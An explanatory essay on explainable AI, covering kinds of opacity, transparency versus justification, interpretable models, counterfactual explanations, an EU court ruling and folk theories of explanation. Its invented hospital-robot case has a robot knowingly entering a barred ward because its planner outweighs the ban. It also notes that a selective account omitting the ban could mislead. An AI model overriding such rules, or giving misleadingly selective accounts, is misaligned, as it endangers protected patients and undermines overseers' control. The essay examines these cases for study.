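# Transparency and explanation for people who work with opaque AI systems: how a system works, and why it acted

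## What a collaborator can be told about an opaque system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people. It developed around machine learning, in which developers set up a learning procedure and the program learns its behaviour from data. Such systems grade tissue samples, score loan applications and steer robots, and most people who work with them did not help build them. Here, a collaborator is a person who works alongside an AI system or robot and must decide whether to rely on it, correct it or stop it. Ideally, the collaborator achieves calibrated reliance, relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about what a collaborator must know to do this, and about whether calibrated reliance is all a collaborator can ask for, especially after a system has knowingly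 broken a rule.

### Opaque to whom

A system is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot understand the factors that decide what it does. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) traced opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the reader's lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Distinguishing these sources is useful because they have different remedies.

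Some AI systems are opaque because people withhold information they could share. A bank may tell an applicant only that the system has decided, although its own staff could find out why. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity, since the party in power could supply the reasons if it wanted to. Secrecy also affects the institutions that buy AI. If a developer doesn't answer a supplier's questions, a hospital that buys from that supplier has no answers to give its nurses. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run, and found that the average score for disclosure had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens to the models after release.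 Some of the fall may come from stricter marking, since the graders made several indicators harder to satisfy that year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

A system can be opaque to people who lack training even when nobody is hiding anything. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a bank's risk-scoring program. A teller who does not know that the program expects a date of birth as year, month, day will enter it incorrectly, and a back-office employee who does not know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk cannot decide on the loan. A short course would teach them both what they need to know, without covering the program's inner parameters.

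Disclosure and training help much less with the opacity of learned models. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the final parameter values. Although they can usually read every one of those values, Zednik explains that the values interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how a particular input becomes a particular output. Müller calls this standard opacity and adds a "deep" kind, which no expert could remove. It is hard to say how much opacity is deep. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, attributes the near impossibility of tracing inputs to outputs to limited time, money and computing power, so better tools would reduce the problem.

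On Humphreys's definition, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps or states that one could cite to explain the output. Opacity therefore varies between people and over time. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes between developers who cannot follow the computation, domain experts who cannot find the scientific idea behind it, and lay users to whom it makes no everyday sense. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes users who get a different output for the same input because somebody has updated the system in the meantime. After such an update, what a collaborator had learned about the system's behaviour may no longer be true.

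### Transparency, explanation and justification

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards institute NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs "is available to individuals interacting with such a system". Woodgate, Collins and colleagues point out in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* that available information is not necessarily usable. Operational transparency covers only how a system works: its inputs, states, rules, computations and limits.

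In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, an event or an account. An explanation is an account that one party gives another in answer to a question. It can fail because the recipient does not understand it or because it is wrong. Many explanations of AI decisions are post hoc, meaning that a separate method or model produces them after the decision. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, and a post hoc explanation can convince people without being faithful.

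Authors use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse. Zhong finds that some authors think an interpretable model is explainable by default, some think the implication holds in the other direction, and others treat the two words as synonyms. Seven of the fifteen practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also considered them interchangeable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confusion makes it harder to decide how much evidence a regulator should ask for. It is usually safer to classify an account by the question it answers than by its author's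 label.

To justify an action is to defend it by the values or norms it upheld, norms being the standards of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another. Müller thinks that people who ask "why?" about a decision often want a justification. An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to hear that the grounds were fair, which a causal history of the output would not show. Woodgate and colleagues report a similar division between causal theories of explanation, which trace the processes that led to an event, and normative theories, on which causes alone cannot explain such things as keeping a promise or following a rule.

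Justifying an action is also different from justifying the use of a system. A hospital could have excellent reasons to buy a robot that later does something unjustifiable. Innani and colleagues define "justifiability" as justifying a system's use, and would defend a cancer-grading tool by its validation record, its fairness across patient groups and its fit with the standard of care.

### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move someone to it

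Philosophers distinguish two senses of "a reason for acting". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved anybody. A motivating reason is the consideration that in fact moved the agent, whether good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning. The house needs it today and there will be no time later, and both facts favour hoovering now. The noise will disturb a considerate neighbour, which counts against it. It will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and this may be the person's motivating reason.

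Suppose the considerate neighbour asks why the person did it. "I had no time later" is true and a decent defence, but if the person acted out of spite, it is not the reason they acted on. Someone can therefore give a good normative reason in place of a bad motivating one without saying anything false. Conversely, if the person honestly believed they would be busy that evening but turns out to be free, the supposed lack of time motivated them, but it was never a fact and so never counted in favour of anything.

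The Encyclopedia does not count goals as motivating reasons in the strict sense. If a person wants a clean house, the clean house is their goal, and their reasons are the considerations in light of which they act. People who ask about an action usually want to know both, and a reason explanation tells them what the agent was aiming at and what it believed.

### An invented case: the robot on the closed ward

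A question can have several true answers, and which of them explains anything depends on who is asking. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, list five answers to why a car is red, including that it reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it, and that the dealer had no other colour. They count a reason as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, apply a similar idea to robots that share space with people, where someone may ask how the robot came to act, what it was trying to achieve, or which norms it recognised.

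In an invented example, a hospital robot is carrying urgent blood to an operating theatre, which needs it within ten minutes. A lift is out of service, so the permitted route takes fourteen minutes. Another route takes six, but it crosses a ward for patients with weak immune systems. The hospital bars robots from that ward, and the robot's map records the ban. The robot faces a norm conflict, a situation in which every available action breaks at least one norm, because it must either trespass or deliver the blood late. It crosses the ward and delivers the blood on time. A nurse on the ward sees it and asks why it came through.

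She could learn how its planner found the route. The planner adds up penalty points for each route and picks the one with the fewest. Each minute of travel adds one point, entering a barred area adds twenty, and each minute past the deadline adds ten more if the cargo is urgent.

| Route | Travel | Barred area | Lateness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted route | 14 | 0 | 40 | 54 |
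| Through the ward | 6 | 20 | 0 | 26 |

With this, the nurse can predict what the robot will do. If its cargo is not urgent, it will go around her ward, which scores 14 points against 26 for crossing. It will also go around with urgent blood if that makes the blood one minute late (24 against 26), but if the blood would be two minutes late, it will cross her ward again (34 against 26). She cannot learn from the arithmetic why crossing a barred ward adds twenty points rather than two hundred.

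She could learn instead which inputs weighed most, in this case the urgent label on the cargo and the signal that the lift was out. Feature attribution methods give this kind of answer by scoring each input by its share in an output. In a case this simple, she can check the answer by changing one input at a time. The robot goes round if the urgent label is removed, or if the lift is back in service, so that the permitted route takes eight minutes. This gives her what she needs for a repair, but she still does not know what the crossing was for. If the lift was running all along, an engineer should look at the sensor, and if the blood was routine, someone mislabelled the box.

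She could instead learn the robot's aim and beliefs. It was trying to get the blood to the theatre within ten minutes, and it believed that the lift was out of service and the permitted route was too slow. ("Aim" and "beliefs" here mean a goal and some estimates stored in software. Whether a machine has aims and beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed.) She could then judge the crossing much as she would judge a colleague's. Pursuing a sensible aim on a false belief about the lift is a different kind of failure from wandering in by accident. Arnold and colleagues draw the same contrast for a robot that lets go of an object. It may have fumbled, or it may have wrongly believed that a user had told it to let go, and an observer who does not know what it was attempting cannot tell which. She still would not know whether the robot's aim and beliefs were good enough grounds for entering a ward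 full of vulnerable patients, or whether the ban played any part in the choice.

Finally, she could learn that the robot ranked the rule that urgent blood arrives on time above the rule that robots keep off the ward. She could then object that an infection on her ward is more dangerous than a four-minute delay in that theatre, or that a call to the desk would have brought someone to the door to carry the blood across, an option nobody had given the planner. Innani and colleagues call the ability to make such a challenge contestability, and they include in it the power to override the system as well as to complain.

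Telling the nurse which rule won only begins to justify the robot's action, because the ranking itself may be wrong. It also does not show her which setting to change. The ranking holds for this delivery but not for every delivery. When the blood is one minute late, the ban scores higher and the robot does not cross. If the robot announced "urgent blood comes first" as its standing rule, the nurse would expect it to cross in cases where it will not.

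### Four views of what is enough

On one view, showing how the system works is enough. A nurse who knows which actions the planner penalizes and how it weights its inputs can predict the robot's behaviour and get it corrected, and explaining the robot's reasons adds little. Others hold that people need the system's reasons, drawing on a psychological theory of how people explain one another's behaviour. A third group holds that a system that breaks a norm should justify its action, which describing its mechanism or motive doesn't do. Arnold and colleagues take this view, at least for social robots. They want a robot that violates expectations to answer by reference to norms that people accept.

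The remaining view is that tested reliability can replace explanation. Innani and colleagues, who take a middle position, cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. The panel treated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability as recommended.

This disagreement is partly about what helps people and partly about what they are owed. If the purpose of an explanation is calibrated reliance, experiments can in principle show which answers produce it and whether a good test record works as well. But if the nurse is owed an answer because the robot broke a rule that protects her patients, being able to predict the next crossing is not enough.

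The views also differ on how true an explanation has to be. Besold and Uckelman accept an approximate explanation if it helps the hearer, whereas Arnold and colleagues require one that accurately represents how the system actually operates. Anyone who wants the system's reasons also has to show that it has some. An engineer can point to the invented robot's stored goal and the penalty for each broken rule, but a large learned model may have no such entries.

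## The view that showing how the system works is enough

The case for operational transparency begins with the fact that people build machines. People explain one another by guessing at aims and beliefs, because nobody has a plan of a colleague's brain. But a robot's designers can record what it does and show the record to the people who work with it. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, conclude that artificial intelligence, because somebody authored it, "needs never be the kind of mystery evolution provides us". If the nurse in the hospital example can see how the robot picked its route, she doesn't have to guess its goal.

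Knowing accurately how a system works also has practical uses. Theodorou and colleagues describe a care robot for elderly patients. Patients who distrust it may refuse to use it and miss their medicine, while patients who trust it too much may keep using it after it breaks down. Both groups would do better if they knew what the robot could do and whether it was working. Developers could find and fix faults by tracing an action back to the sensor reading that triggered it, much as programmers step through ordinary code.

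Advocates of this view also worry that people credit machines with minds. One of the Principles of Robotics from the EPSRC, a British research funding council, is that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that "their machine nature should be transparent". *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) cites evidence that people over-identify with machines, even to their own detriment. Someone with this worry would think that telling the nurse the robot "wanted to help the surgeon" makes the problem worse, and that a diagram of its planner is safer.

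However, people can build a system that they cannot read. The developers of a learned model do not set its parameter values, so they determine less of how it works than a route planner's programmers do. Defenders of the view have responded either by building models that people can read or by producing simplified accounts of unreadable ones.

### Live displays of a robot's control states

Theodorou and colleagues' standard for robots is that a user should be able to get, at any time, an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, and of anything unexpected that has happened. An alarm that goes off only when the robot detects its own abnormal behaviour would not meet this standard, because the robot may not detect it.

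The ABOD3 software draws the robot's plan as a diagram. Each element flashes when the planner calls it, glows according to how often the planner has called it, and dims when the calls stop. The planner may make thousands of calls a minute, so users can hide the lower branches and watch only the main ones.

Wortham and colleagues connected this display to R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. R5 has six "drives", ranked by priority, each of which can run only when a certain condition is met. Roam, the lowest, runs whenever the robot is not sleeping. Protect Motors stops the robot and signals for help if the motors draw too much current. Sleep shuts the robot down for a fixed period to save its battery. The priority of Sleep rises over time, but it can run only when the robot is close to an obstacle. If R5 stops beside a wall with its lights off, an onlooker may think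 it has broken down, but someone with the display can see that Sleep is active.

The display improved observers' understanding of the robot, both online and in person. The researchers had also expected it to make people less inclined to describe the robot in mental terms, but the online results showed the opposite. Among people who watched a video of R5, 65% of those who saw the display said that the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Among visitors who saw the robot in person at a science centre, 56% said so with the display and 46% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence hardly changed in either setting. The researchers suggest that online viewers were surprised by how many steps it takes to get around a room.

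The experiment is weak evidence that displays encourage people to see a mind, since it had only 45 online participants and a result of borderline statistical significance, and it provides no evidence that displays discourage this. It also couldn't separate the effect of showing how the robot works from the effect of showing why it acted, because the labels on the screen, such as "Protect Motors" and "Detect Human", described purposes. A fairer test would compare this display with one that had neutral labels, and with a spoken explanation of what the robot was trying to do.

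A live display shows which part of the plan is running, but not why the designers wrote the plan that way. For example, R5 sleeps only near obstacles because a robot that shut down in the middle of an open floor could trip somebody. The paper gives that reason, but an observer who sees the word "Sleep" light up cannot learn it from the screen.

### Three levels of agent transparency

Military researchers have a more elaborate scheme for what a display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from a standard theory of situation awareness, on which a person has to perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. They apply this to an operator who supervises an autonomous agent such as an unmanned vehicle:

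- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those projections.

An operator does not always need all three, and one in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If the display reveals that an agent is unreliable, it succeeds when the operator trusts the agent less.

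One interface they discuss shows what the second level adds. A planning agent recommends sending a vehicle that is not the closest to the target. On the operator's map, the size of each icon represents how soon the vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity represents how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The closest vehicle's icon is large but faint, so the operator understands that it lacks the right equipment. Without the opacity cue, the recommendation would look like a mistake.

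This already answers a "why" question. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the first level gives "the what" and the second "the why". They based the model partly on the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, a way of designing agents around what they take to be true, what they are to achieve and what they have committed to doing. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The mule's display includes the top "motivator" behind its current action, such as saving time or conserving resources. If an agent reports that its plan respects three constraints, the paper explains, an operator with intelligence that one of them no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it.

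Defenders of the view have now conceded that people need some of the "why". They can reply that this concedes little, because the goal on the screen is a part of the machinery like any other. The designers stored it, and the display shows it. For robots with stored goals, this reply seems right. Showing how such a robot works is almost the same as giving its reasons, and the remaining dispute is mostly about wording and whether it misleads people. The reply does not carry over to a learned model without stored goals, because someone has to construct the second level for it and may get it wrong.

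The concession also doesn't cover norms. Level 2 treats a no-fly zone as a constraint on the plan, alongside fuel and terrain. On the nurse's ward, a display like this would show that the planner had treated the ban as outweighed, but not whether a rule protecting patients should be weighed against minutes of delay at all.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes that developers make models that learn from data readable from the start. They would constrain a model's form, for example by limiting it to a few rules, so that the people who use it can follow it.

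Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a substitute with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The whole model predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds, and no arrest otherwise:

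- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

A judge can apply the rule list by hand and see what it leaves out. Neither the rule list nor COMPAS considers how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use COMPAS do not know this. A judge using the rule list would know that she has to consider it herself. Short models also reduce clerical mistakes. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

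Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the usual objection, that simple models are less accurate, is generally false when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. Many different models then fit the data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, and a large set of good models is likely to include some simple ones. When Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, for example, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a basic statistical model. Because the power engineers could follow the simpler model, they were able to point out problems in the data.

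Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language, where the input usually determines the right answer. For example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. This makes her remedy much less widely applicable. It suits credit scores, bail decisions and maintenance schedules, but people who work with a robot that recognises objects by camera, or with a language model, are relying on a network that nobody can read in this way.

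When readable models do work, there may be thousands to choose from. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all of the near-optimal small decision trees for a dataset, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. Users can then pick a tree that fits their knowledge of the field. But having so many trees makes it harder to regard any one of them as a full explanation of a decision, because two equally accurate trees can rely on different factors, so that the same defendant fails under one and passes under the other. Each tree shows exactly how it reached its result, but the people who chose it have to answer why the court installed it and whether being a 19-year-old man is a fair ground for staying in jail.

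### Attribution and counterfactuals in a small example

When a model is too complex to read, developers often add a post hoc explanation, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A small invented example with exact answers that are easy to work out shows how the two types differ.

A phone company gives applicants 3 points for each year at their current address and 2 points for each €1,000 of monthly income, and takes off 4 points for each €1,000 of debt. It accepts anyone who scores at least 9. One applicant has lived at her address for a year, earns €3,000 a month and owes €2,000. Her score is 3 + 6 − 8 = 1, so the company turns her down.

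To attribute this result to her inputs, the company needs something to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant has lived at the same address for four years, earns €2,000 and owes €1,000, for a score of 12 + 4 − 4 = 12. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average.

| Input | Weight | Her value | Average | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
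| Years at address | 3 | 1 | 4 | −9 |
| Income (€1,000 a month) | 2 | 3 | 2 | +2 |
| Debt (€1,000) | −4 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

The contributions add up to −11, which is the difference between 12 and 1. They show that what set her apart from the average applicant was mainly her address. But the company could have compared her with people who have recently moved to the city. If those people average one year at their address and have the same average income and debt as applicants overall, her address contributes nothing and her debt becomes the main problem. Both attributions are correct, but an applicant who sees only one won't know how much depends on the comparison, and neither shows why a year at an address is worth three points.

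A counterfactual is more practical. If she had no debt, she would score 3 + 6 = 9 and the company would accept her, and she may be able to do something about the debt. But this is only one of several true counterfactuals. She would also pass if she earned €7,000 a month, or if she had lived at her address for four years. Each holds only if everything else stays the same. If she pays off the debt and then moves to a new flat, her score will be 6, and the company will turn her down again because of the move, which the counterfactual about her debt didn't cover.

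Here, anyone can check the answers against the formula. A large network has far more than three weights, so developers have to approximate unless they inspect its internals, as some researchers now do with language models. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk explains that the most popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, use simple surrogate models to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular decision. Rudin objects that a surrogate cannot match the original everywhere, since otherwise nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

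A surrogate can predict a model's outputs well and still misidentify the inputs the model uses. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in her data, so a surrogate could fit the predictions closely with the rule that black defendants will be arrested, even though race was not one of the model's inputs. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. For images, the corresponding method highlights the regions that mattered most, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin gives the example of a husky picture in which the highlighted regions look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

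Counterfactuals are more reliable, since a developer can check one by changing the input and running the model again. But Rudin has doubts about using them, because the smallest change to the input may not be the easiest one for the person to make, and the model cannot account for circumstances that aren't in its database.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a real refusal much like the invented one. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy protected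 the rest. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should have the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the calculation is complex, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used. The judges added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed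 if her data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

This rules out only the crudest version of the view, that a company has explained a decision once it has disclosed everything. The Court of Justice of the European Union says the customer is owed an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result, but it does not require the agency to justify its weights. The explanation must be understandable and must accurately describe what happened. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it sent the customer, it has to explain how it arrived at the real one.

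The purpose of this right, according to the judgment, is to let people contest decisions, and a counterfactual alone may serve that purpose badly. The invented applicant who hears only about her debt can check whether the company has the right figure. She can't object that her address counts for too much, because she doesn't know that it counts at all. The requirement that she understand which data the company used would fill part of this gap. (The nurse would get no help from the ruling, which concerns decisions about a person made from that person's own data.)

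### Dependence on experts

Pamuk argues that both counterfactuals and transparency leave people dependent on others, even when the information is correct. She is concerned with governments, and imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child. It might tell them to keep appointments, but it might also tell them to move house or get psychiatric treatment. With so much at stake, the parents would have to comply, even though they couldn't judge whether the advice made sense. Existing methods also tend to produce only a few of the possible counterfactuals, so whoever designs how they are selected gains influence over how the parents live.

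Fuller disclosure makes people depend on experts, because most people cannot interpret technical information about a model. These experts often work for the companies that built it, and they can choose what to explain. Pamuk points to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county was unusually open, publishing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, but the debate stayed largely among academics instead of reaching the families concerned.

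The best reply starts from Pamuk's concession that transparency can help citizens contest decisions, especially compared with total opacity. People depend on experts in most areas of life, and it matters a great deal whom those experts answer to. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to give it to a regulator or a court, so that a public body rather than the vendor decides how much the person may see. Readable models go further, since a defendant can understand three rules about age and prior offences without an expert's help. Pamuk proposes that officials publicly justify the whole system by political standards, but this also requires experts, because someone has to measure whom the system's errors affect before anyone can defend or attack those errors.

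This reply answers the charge that transparency merely moves power from officials to technicians. It is a weaker answer to a parent who can read the screening rule and finds that her postcode raised her child's risk score. She understands how the system reached its result and can predict what it will do if she moves, but nobody has told her why a postcode should count against her.

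## The view that people need the system's reasons

A parent who asks why her postcode counts may want the rule justified. Others who ask "why?" want the reasons behind an action. Some psychologists and roboticists think AI systems should give those reasons, and they base this view on a theory of how people explain one another's actions.

### Causes, reasons and enabling factors

The theory comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. In *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, Malle (2003) proposed that people first decide whether a behaviour was intentional, and that their answer determines which kinds of explanation make sense to them. This was an alternative to Harold Kelley's theory, which textbooks had long followed. Kelley held that people find the cause of a behaviour by noticing what tends to be present when it occurs and absent when it doesn't.

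Malle's *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (2000), a manual for researchers who classify explanations, distinguishes explanations of unintentional behaviour from explanations of intentional behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour by citing causes. For example, Anne yawned in the lecture because she had slept badly, and it would be odd to ask what she yawned for. People can explain intentional behaviour by citing the person's reasons, which Malle takes to be mental states the person had when deciding to act. These may be desires (she watered the plants because she wanted them to grow), beliefs (she turned the salesman down because she thought the price was too high) or valuings, such as liking or enjoying something.

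People can also explain an intentional action without giving the agent's reasons. They may cite the causal history of those reasons, meaning whatever led the agent to have them. In Knobe and Malle's example, Jessie's reason for punishing her son is that he broke a window. An observer might add that she is a tyrant, which may be why the broken window moved her to punish him, but she did not think "I am a tyrant, so I should punish my son". People may also cite enabling factors, which let an agent carry out an intention. For example, Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee. The coffee explains how she managed to finish, but not why she wanted to.

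Applied to the hospital robot that crossed a closed ward, the scheme gives these explanations:

| Kind | What it cites | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | What brought about an unintended event | Its wheels slipped and it rolled through the door |
| Reason | What the agent wanted and believed | It was trying to deliver the blood within ten minutes and took the lift to be out of service |
| Causal history of reasons | What led the agent to have those reasons | Its developers built it to give urgent cargo priority |
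| Enabling factor | What let the agent succeed | The ward doors open automatically |

Malle tests whether an explanation gives a reason by adding "and that was her reason for choosing to do it" and checking whether the result makes sense. "The other route would have made the blood late, and that was its reason for choosing to cross the ward" passes. A similar sentence about the automatic doors fails, because the planner took no account of doors. For a consideration to count as a reason, the agent must have been at least dimly aware of it and regarded it as suitable grounds for acting. People disagree about whether a machine can meet these conditions.

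This makes the difference between "why" and "how" precise. Citing an enabling factor takes the intention for granted, so Malle treats it as an answer to "How was this possible?" From a log showing that the robot's map loaded, its motors ran and the doors opened, the nurse could learn how it crossed the ward but not why it set out, and more entries of the same kind would not help. The scores in the planner are harder to classify. The planner weighed the lateness of the blood against the ban, so both belong among the robot's reasons, if it has any. But the planner did not work out how large the penalty for entering should be. Somebody chose that number, and the choice is part of the causal history.

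The scheme has no separate category for rules. Malle classifies "I had to" as a desire, reasoning that the speaker wanted to meet an obligation. A researcher could therefore record that the robot took the ban into account, but not whether it was right to override the ban.

Psychologists also disagree about what the categories are. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) proposes seven, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, and uses them to classify both the behaviour and its explanation. This rival theory still assumes that people look for different causes behind different types of behaviour, and the argument about machines relies on little more than that assumption.

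### What people expect from robots

In *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied the theory to machines. They argued that people will treat autonomous systems as intentional agents and so expect the same kinds of explanation from them as from each other. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf write that a robot would therefore have to tell its own intentional actions from accidents, and explain the actions by reasons and the accidents by causes. They criticise researchers who concentrate on making algorithms transparent, often guided by their own intuitions about what transparency is. Thellman and de Graaf think that an engineer who has to verify a robot's software may want a decision tree, but that other people want to hear about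 beliefs and desires.

There is some evidence that people expect this. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most explanations that described the robot in human terms cited what it perceived, wanted or thought, and very few cited its feelings.

But people who think of a robot as having beliefs may credit it with too many. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tries to fool a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looks away. Nineteen percent of them explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably have no beliefs about other minds. Those viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. Thellman and de Graaf conclude that robots should do more to correct such mistakes, for instance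 by explaining themselves. An advocate of operational transparency could conclude that robots should avoid the language of belief altogether. The experiment doesn't settle whether they should, because it didn't test how different explanations would change people's assumptions about the robot.

Not everyone who talks about a robot's beliefs thinks it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that people can do this without supposing that the beliefs really exist. He adds that few studies of human-robot interaction have tried to find out whether people think the beliefs are real.

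### Contrast, selection and conversation

Tim Miller's review of the social science of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), supports de Graaf and Malle's thesis and adds more about what makes an answer good. Miller found that explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. If the nurse means "why did it come through here rather than go round?", the answer is that going round would have made the blood late. If she means "rather than call the desk?", the answer is that nobody had given the planner that option. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes an autonomous car that makes an emergency stop when another vehicle merges, although it could have slowed down smoothly or kept its speed. Telling a passenger that the other vehicle merged explains why the car reacted,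 but not why it made an emergency stop.

Only two of the explanations in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* mentioned an alternative action. This is weak evidence against Miller, because he doesn't expect people to state the alternative. But it does mean the wording of a question often won't show which contrast the person has in mind, so a system will have to guess or ask.

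Miller also found that people explain an event by picking one or two of its many causes. As Thellman and de Graaf point out, nobody wants to hear every belief, sub-goal and rejected action that a system tracked. But a selective explanation can mislead without being false, as when a robot tells the nurse about the urgent blood and leaves out the ban.

Finally, explanation is social. It is part of a conversation and depends on what the listener already knows. A theatre nurse who ordered the blood needs to hear only about the lift, while the ward nurse may not know there was any blood.

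### Explaining a self-driving car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people explain a machine's behavior by its purposes. They animated 14 traffic scenarios seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians. Fifty-four people in the United States each watched seven scenarios and wrote what the blue car did, why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. The researchers told half of these people that the car was self-driving. Another 382 people then rated the answers, except for the descriptions of what the car did.

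When the researchers asked only what the car did, 138 of the 361 descriptions (38%) still contained phrases that express purpose. This is a loose measure, because it came from a keyword search in which the most common phrase was "wait to", which people may write about any car that has stopped. Of the 986 other answers, 719 (73%) mixed at least two kinds of explanation. For example, one writer said that the car saw the crossing (part of the mechanism) and that it stopped for the pedestrians to cross (a purpose). Gyevnar and colleagues do not report separately how often people named mechanisms, so the study can't show that purposes came up more often than mechanisms.

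Raters preferred answers to the "why" and "how" questions over descriptions of what would have changed the car's behaviour, by almost the same margin for each question. Whichever question a writer was answering, raters rated answers higher when they saw them as referring to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Seeing such references predicted quality ratings better than seeing references to other road users or to the road layout and traffic laws. It was also the best predictor of whether raters thought an answer helped them judge when to trust the car. These results support including purposes in explanations, but they give no reason to leave mechanisms out.

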